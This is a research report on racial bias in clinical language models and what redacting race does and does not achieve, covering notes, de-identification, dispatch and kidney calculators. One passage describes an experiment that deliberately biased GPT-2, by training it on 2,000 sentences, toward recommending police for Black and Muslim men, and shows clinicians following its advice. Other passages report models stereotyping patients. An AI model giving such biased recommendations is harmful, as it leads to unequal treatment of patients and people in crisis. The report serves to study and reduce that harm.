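Switching the feature off helped in a simple task. When asked to invent a patient who abuses cocaine, the smaller model made the patient Black 88% of the time. Telling it to avoid stereotypes reduced this to 64%, and switching off the feature reduced it to 46%.

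The results were much weaker in more realistic tasks, such as judging a patient's risk of a condition from their history or deciding whether to give pain medication. The researchers added a stated race to otherwise identical cases and found small but statistically significant differences in every task. These differences didn't always disadvantage Black patients. The smaller model was more likely to recommend pain medication for them, while the larger model was less likely to. Switching off a wider set of race-related features left the differences unchanged in three of five tasks and reduced them slightly in the other two. Instructing the models not to make assumptions based on race worked better, reducing the difference in four tasks, but it overcorrected in the fifth.

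Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in complex cases race is spread across many features and entangled with medical concepts. If so, removing it could also remove information the model needs.

### Whether people catch biased advice

In most proposed uses, a clinician makes the final decision and could in principle reject biased advice. Adam, Ghassemi and three colleagues tested whether people do so in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022), a separate experiment with 438 clinicians and 516 people without medical expertise.

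Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline about men in a mental health emergency. The researchers randomly varied whether each man was Black or White, and whether the summary identified him as Muslim. Participants chose whether to send medical help or call the police, with instructions to call the police only if they thought the man might turn violent.

One group got no advice, and the others got advice from either an unbiased version of GPT-2, an early language model, or a version deliberately biased toward recommending the police for Black and Muslim men. Training on 2,000 short sentences was enough to create the bias. The advice was either a recommendation to call for police or medical help, or a flag that the system had detected a risk of violence.

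The table gives the odds of calling the police for a Black man relative to a White man, with 95% confidence intervals. A value of 1 means no difference.

| Advice | Clinicians | Non-experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.84 (0.60–1.17) | 1.10 (0.81–1.50) |
| Biased recommendation | 1.54 (1.06–2.25) | 1.55 (1.13–2.11) |
| Biased flag | 1.12 (0.76–1.65) | 1.02 (0.73–1.42) |

Biased recommendations created a racial difference that was not detectable without advice, and clinical experience did little to prevent it. The pattern was similar for Muslim men. When the advice came as flags, neither group showed a significant difference.

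The intervals for recommendations and flags overlap considerably, so these figures alone don't prove that flags are safer. Better evidence comes from how often participants followed the advice. When the biased model recommended the police, clinicians' odds of calling them were 2.82 times as high as when it didn't. When it raised a flag instead, the odds ratio was 0.87, statistically indistinguishable from no influence. For non-experts, the odds ratios were 3.82 with recommendations and 0.99 with flags.

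Flags also weakened the unbiased model's influence, from 2.74 to 1.57 among clinicians and from 2.87 to 1.18 among non-experts. A hospital that switched from recommendations to flags might therefore reduce the harm from bad advice but also lose some of the benefit of good advice.

The bias in this experiment was deliberate and consistent, and newer models may not behave that way. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) compared how eleven LLMs responded to emergency calls that described the suspect as a Black man or gave no race. Mentioning race had no measurable effect in three of the five scenarios. In English, the models escalated slightly more for a Black man acting aggressively outside a bar, and less for a Black man following someone home.

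Bias like that in the notes simulation would be harder for people to catch than the bias in the hotline experiment. The call summaries stated each man's race, but physicians mostly can't tell a patient's race from a redacted note. The effect is also too small to see in individual cases. If a model recommended a treatment for 76.5% of eligible White patients and 73.5% of eligible Black patients, an audit would need more than 3,000 patients of each race for an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test.

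## What removing race from notes does and does not achieve

Adam and colleagues conclude that deleting explicit racial identifiers from notes is "not sufficient to obscure patient race". They therefore call for continuous audits of any model trained on clinical notes, before and after deployment, and for automated fairness checks at every stage, starting with data collection.

Ghassemi and her coauthors do not conclude that redaction is useless, since their simulation didn't test that. They also do not claim that a model able to detect race will use it. If past treatment had depended only on patients' illnesses, estimating race would do little to improve a model's predictions of treatment.

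### Deleting the words that name race

Deleting stated race eliminates one problem, a model's response to the word itself. In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) tested teams of LLMs on 120 emergency cases, using versions that differed only in the patient's stated race. The teams rated Black patients as more urgent by an average of 0.02 to 0.07 levels on a five-level scale. When no model in the team saw any race, the gap was necessarily zero because the versions were identical. Removing race barely affected accuracy, changing the average error by at most 0.04 levels.

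But race has to be deleted before the models rate the case. The five models in each team first rated each case separately, then discussed it over two rounds and passed their ratings to a final step that made the decision. Hiding race only at that final step changed the gap by no more than about 0.02 levels, and sometimes widened it, because the ratings already reflected the patient's stated race. A hospital that redacts a note after another model has scored the patient could have the same problem. Instructing every model to set stereotypes aside widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and team structure.

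This experiment can't show what happens with proxies, because the two versions differed only in stated race. Real patients' notes differ in many other ways.

A test on real notes gave mixed results. In *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing*, Chaturvedi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used a small Llama model to predict whether patients would soon be diagnosed with type 2 diabetes, based on their notes. They compared results with and without the prompt's usual line giving the patient's age, race and gender. The notes came from a private hospital and from MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Beth Israel database. The table shows the difference between Black patients and all others, in percentage points.

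| Black patients compared with others | With demographics | Without demographics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private hospital: flagged as at risk | +9 | +1 |
| Private hospital: future diabetes cases caught | +13 | +3 |
| MIMIC-IV: flagged as at risk | +4 | −12 |
| MIMIC-IV: future diabetes cases caught | −3 | −23 |

Removing the line nearly closed the gap at the private hospital but opened a large one in MIMIC-IV, where the model then missed many more of the Black patients who went on to develop diabetes. In both places, the model flagged Black patients less often relative to others without the line, so the effect on the gap depended on where it had started. Perhaps the model had been raising its estimates for patients described as Black, since diabetes is more common among Black Americans, and this had offset a tendency to underestimate their risk from the MIMIC-IV notes. For Asian patients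 in MIMIC-IV, removing the line shrank the gap in cases caught from 41 points in their favor to 6.

These figures are uncertain. The model did little better than guessing on MIMIC-IV, with an AUC of 0.54, and only 147 of the test patients there developed diabetes, so the results for each racial group are based on few people. The deleted line also contained age and gender, and Chaturvedi and colleagues do not describe deleting race from the notes themselves. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a model with less demographic information will be fairer.

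### Deleting proxies as well

Adam and colleagues removed the 25 words that most strongly predicted each race, which weakened the signal models could use to infer race but didn't eliminate it. This also removed clinical information, because the deleted words included "sickle", "asthma", "bruising" and "anuric", which describes a patient who is producing no urine, often a sign of kidney failure.

Removing "sickle" from notes may prevent a model from identifying sickle cell disease, which matters a great deal when the patient is in pain. Words about skin are important in intensive care because many patients can't move and are at risk of pressure injuries. Adam and colleagues note that these injuries are preventable and can cause pain and infection. Deleting "reddened" to hide race would make a model worse at detecting these injuries in all patients. It would also hide the pattern that led the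 researchers to suspect that nurses were missing skin damage in Black patients.

Other proxies, such as an area code or the name of a neighborhood, can be deleted with less loss because they rarely affect how a doctor should treat someone. The best evidence on how much this kind of deletion achieves comes from criminal justice. A California law passed in 2022 requires prosecutors to make an initial charging decision after reading a police report with names, skin color and explicit mentions of race hidden. In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) evaluated bc2, a tool they built for this purpose. Prosecutors used it in at least 119,030 cases in 2025. The tool uses an LLM to delete everything the law lists, as well as locations, hairstyles, and hair and eye color.

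The researchers estimated how well a model could distinguish White from non-White arrestees in the same county, using 1,445 police reports:

| Information available | AUC |
| --- | --- |
| Full report | 0.82 |
| After the deletions required by law | 0.70 |
| After bc2's additional deletions | 0.63 |
| Only basic facts, such as the county and alleged offense | 0.53 |

Prosecutors need the basic facts, so 0.53 is roughly the lowest score that any redaction could reach. The extra deletions removed 43% of the signal above that level that remained after the legally required deletions. This is a substantial reduction, and prosecutors can mostly do without the deleted information.

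The estimate assumes perfect redaction. Walia and colleagues had an LLM rate the racial clues in each original report, then left out the ratings for clues that redaction should remove. In a separate check, bc2 left in at least one item it should have deleted in 6.7% of reports. An earlier version did so in 30%, partly because it missed abbreviations such as "B/M" for a Black man. The list of six terms in the 2022 notes study contained no abbreviations.

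Walia and colleagues also chose to leave some clues to race in place. A victim's words in African-American Vernacular English may suggest someone's race, but Walia and colleagues argue that a prosecutor should see the victim's account unaltered. Clinical facts such as sickle cell disease may also suggest race yet be needed for care, and this conflict is probably more common in clinical notes.

### Human readers and models

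Redaction is more promising when the reader is a person. Most physicians in the 2022 survey couldn't tell a patient's race from a redacted note. A model can learn from thousands of patients that "husband" is slightly more common in White patients' notes, and combine that with hundreds of other weak clues. A person reading one note is unlikely to do this.

In a hospital, however, the clinicians who treat a patient usually know or can guess the patient's race. Redacted notes could make a difference mainly for people who judge a case from the record, such as a specialist giving a remote second opinion.

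The study of police reports doesn't establish how well redaction hides race from people, because the researchers used an LLM's ratings instead of asking prosecutors to guess race. They acknowledge that experienced prosecutors could be better or worse at guessing than an LLM. A prosecutor may know things about the county that an LLM doesn't, while an LLM may pick up patterns that no person would notice.

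People may also assume a race when redaction hides it. Walia and colleagues warn that if most arrestees in a county belong to one disadvantaged group, prosecutors may assume that every redacted report involves a member of that group and treat everyone more harshly. The physicians in the notes survey made a similar default assumption when they mostly answered "White". Walia and colleagues have completed a randomized trial of whether race-blind review changes charging decisions, but their paper doesn't include the results.

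### Names that de-identification misses

De-identification removes some clues to race along with patients' names, but less reliably for some groups than for others. For *In the Name of Fairness* (2023), Xiao, Lim and colleagues, including Ghassemi as senior author, tested nine de-identification tools on 16,000 notes. They made the notes from 100 hospital discharge records by inserting names that varied in gender, popularity and the racial group most associated with them.

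The nine tools found between 63% and 97% of the names, and for eight of them the share differed significantly by race. The researchers measured this gap as the average distance between each racial group's rate and the overall rate. The largest gap was 4.5 percentage points, for NeuroNER, an open-source tool that found 94% of names overall. The commercial services from Amazon, Microsoft and Google had gaps of 2.2 to 2.5 points, and all three did better on White and Hispanic names than on Black and Asian ones. On average, the tools detected even rare White names more reliably than more common Asian names.

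Philter, the only tool without a measurable racial gap, was a poor alternative. It missed a fifth of the names, and only 23% of the words it marked as names were names.

Some names are hard to detect because they are also ordinary words or places, such as "An" and "Cleveland". But this doesn't explain the racial gap, which persisted when Xiao and colleagues compared only names with other meanings. After they trained NeuroNER further on clinical text containing names from all the groups, its racial gap fell from 4.4 to 1.9 points and it found more names overall. Training on the same text with only the most popular names widened the gap to 6.5 points.

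A missed name is primarily a privacy failure, and these gaps make this failure more common for some groups. A missed name can also undermine the redaction of race, since a name like "Priya" or "Jamila" may reveal as much about a patient's background as a word on the redaction list.

### Removing race from inside a model

Another approach leaves the text unchanged and changes how the model processes it. A language model converts a note into vectors (long lists of numbers), and other software can often predict race from them. To prevent this, researchers can train a second model to predict race from the vectors while training the first to make that prediction fail. The first model is also trained to perform its original task, so in principle it learns to discard information about race and keep the rest.

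*Vectors Are Not Neutral*, a May 2026 study from Vanderbilt University, applied this method to a Llama model that summarized hospital stays. The researchers used equal numbers of patients from five racial categories, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. They targeted the vector for the last piece of text before the summary begins. A classifier predicted race correctly from that vector about 23% of the time without the method and 20.3% of the time with it, a rate statistically indistinguishable from guessing. The quality of the summaries hardly changed.

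This success was narrow. The vector had contained little information about race to begin with. A different vector, the average over the whole input, still allowed correct predictions of race about 32% of the time, and targeting that vector directly only reduced the figure to 31%. The effect also faded when the researchers continued training the model, and accuracy from the original vector rose back to about 23%.

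The summaries still revealed race. A classifier was right 29.9% of the time on summaries from the treated model, 30.6% on those from the untreated model, and 29.8% on those written by clinicians. The clues probably lie largely in the medical content, which any useful summary has to include.

Telling the untreated model to be neutral about demographics didn't help either. Race remained predictable from its vectors, and 46% of its summaries now contained terms such as "race" or "racial identity", mostly echoing the instruction.

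Ghassemi reports in her slides that removing demographic information from the internal representations of models that detect disease in medical images can make them fair without a significant loss of performance. But that fairness is only "locally optimal" and does not carry over to new settings, so a hospital can't rely on a fairness test done elsewhere.

According to the same slides, the image models that encoded less demographic information tended to be fairer in new settings than those chosen for their fairness in the original one. Removing race from a representation may therefore be useful, even though it does not guarantee fairness. Whether this holds for clinical notes is unknown.

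### Whether a model should use race at all

Much of the public debate about removing race from medicine concerns calculators rather than notes. According to KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026), a growing number of medical specialties and institutions have moved away from tools that use race.

The best-known example is an equation that estimates kidney function from a blood test. Older versions gave Black patients a higher estimate than other patients with the same test result, which made their kidneys seem healthier. The Markup's *Is the patient Black?* (2025) describes how this delayed Black patients' access to transplants. A 2021 equation leaves race out, but health systems have adopted it unevenly (McGovern, *From Equation to Equity*, 2026). Twelve health systems in the Philadelphia area agreed to drop race from four calculators. *Health systems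 remove race from clinical algorithms*, published by the nurse leaders' organization AONL, reports that 721 patients have moved onto or up the transplant waiting list since those systems began using the race-free kidney equation.

Deleting race from a note is very different from dropping it from a calculator. In the old kidney equation, race was a single input with a known effect, so removing it removed that effect entirely. A model trained on notes has no single input for race, and nobody knows in advance which other words will serve as proxies for race.

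Removing race can be harder than it looks, even from structured data. Abdalla and colleagues consider models that receive values already adjusted for race, use race directly, infer it from proxies, or have separate versions for different races. They argue that the intuitive fix fails in all four situations. For example, a model trained on old estimates of kidney function would learn from numbers that included the kidney equation's racial adjustment, even if its developers had deleted the race column.

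The case for leaving race out is strongest when including it does not improve predictions. In *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026) trained models on about 376,000 emergency visits to Beth Israel, with and without race as an input. The AUC was 0.839 with race and 0.838 without. Yet including race raised the predicted chance of admission by an average of 1.9 percentage points for White patients, and lowered it by 3.1 points for Black patients and 5.0 points for Hispanic patients.

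Those shifts follow the hospital's past decisions, since it had admitted 43% of White patients, 29% of Black patients and 25% of Hispanic patients. The study can't show how much of that difference was medically justified. But a developer who used race here would gain almost no accuracy and risk reinforcing any unjustified part of the difference.

A third position is to use race only where it helps the group concerned. Ghassemi's slides illustrate this with *When Personalization Harms*, a 2023 paper by Vinith Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Berk Ustun. Adding a group attribute to a model can make it more accurate overall but less accurate for some of the people whose attribute it uses. One cause is a model too simple to represent how attributes interact. For example, a model that adds a fixed amount of risk for being male and another for being older can't capture a risk that rises faster with age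 in women than in men. In the slides, a sleep apnea model that used sex and age did worse for younger men and older women. Another cause is that developers usually tune models for average performance, which can favor one group at another's expense.

As a remedy, the slides propose a "fair use" audit, which checks whether each group gets better predictions when the model uses an attribute such as race. In an audit of models that predicted deaths among patients with acute kidney injury, using race made the predictions worse for Black men on every measure. The researchers also considered separate models for each group and a model that ignored race, but no single solution fixed every problem.

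Ghassemi recommends that developers use audits to decide when a group attribute such as race is worth using, rather than always removing it or always using it. She says that health data contain "deeply embedded proxies for societal biases" and advises developers to correct bias in how the data are produced where they can. She also warns in her slides that "not all gaps can be corrected". Closing a gap can make a model worse overall, so someone has to decide which differences are clinically acceptable.

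These audits require data on patients' race, so a hospital that deletes race from the text it gives a model can keep self-reported race in a separate field for auditors. Ghassemi also recommends checking social conditions separately from race. In her group's research, Black race was only weakly correlated with neighborhood measures such as the share of households receiving food stamps, so an audit by race alone could miss a model that does badly for patients from poor neighborhoods.
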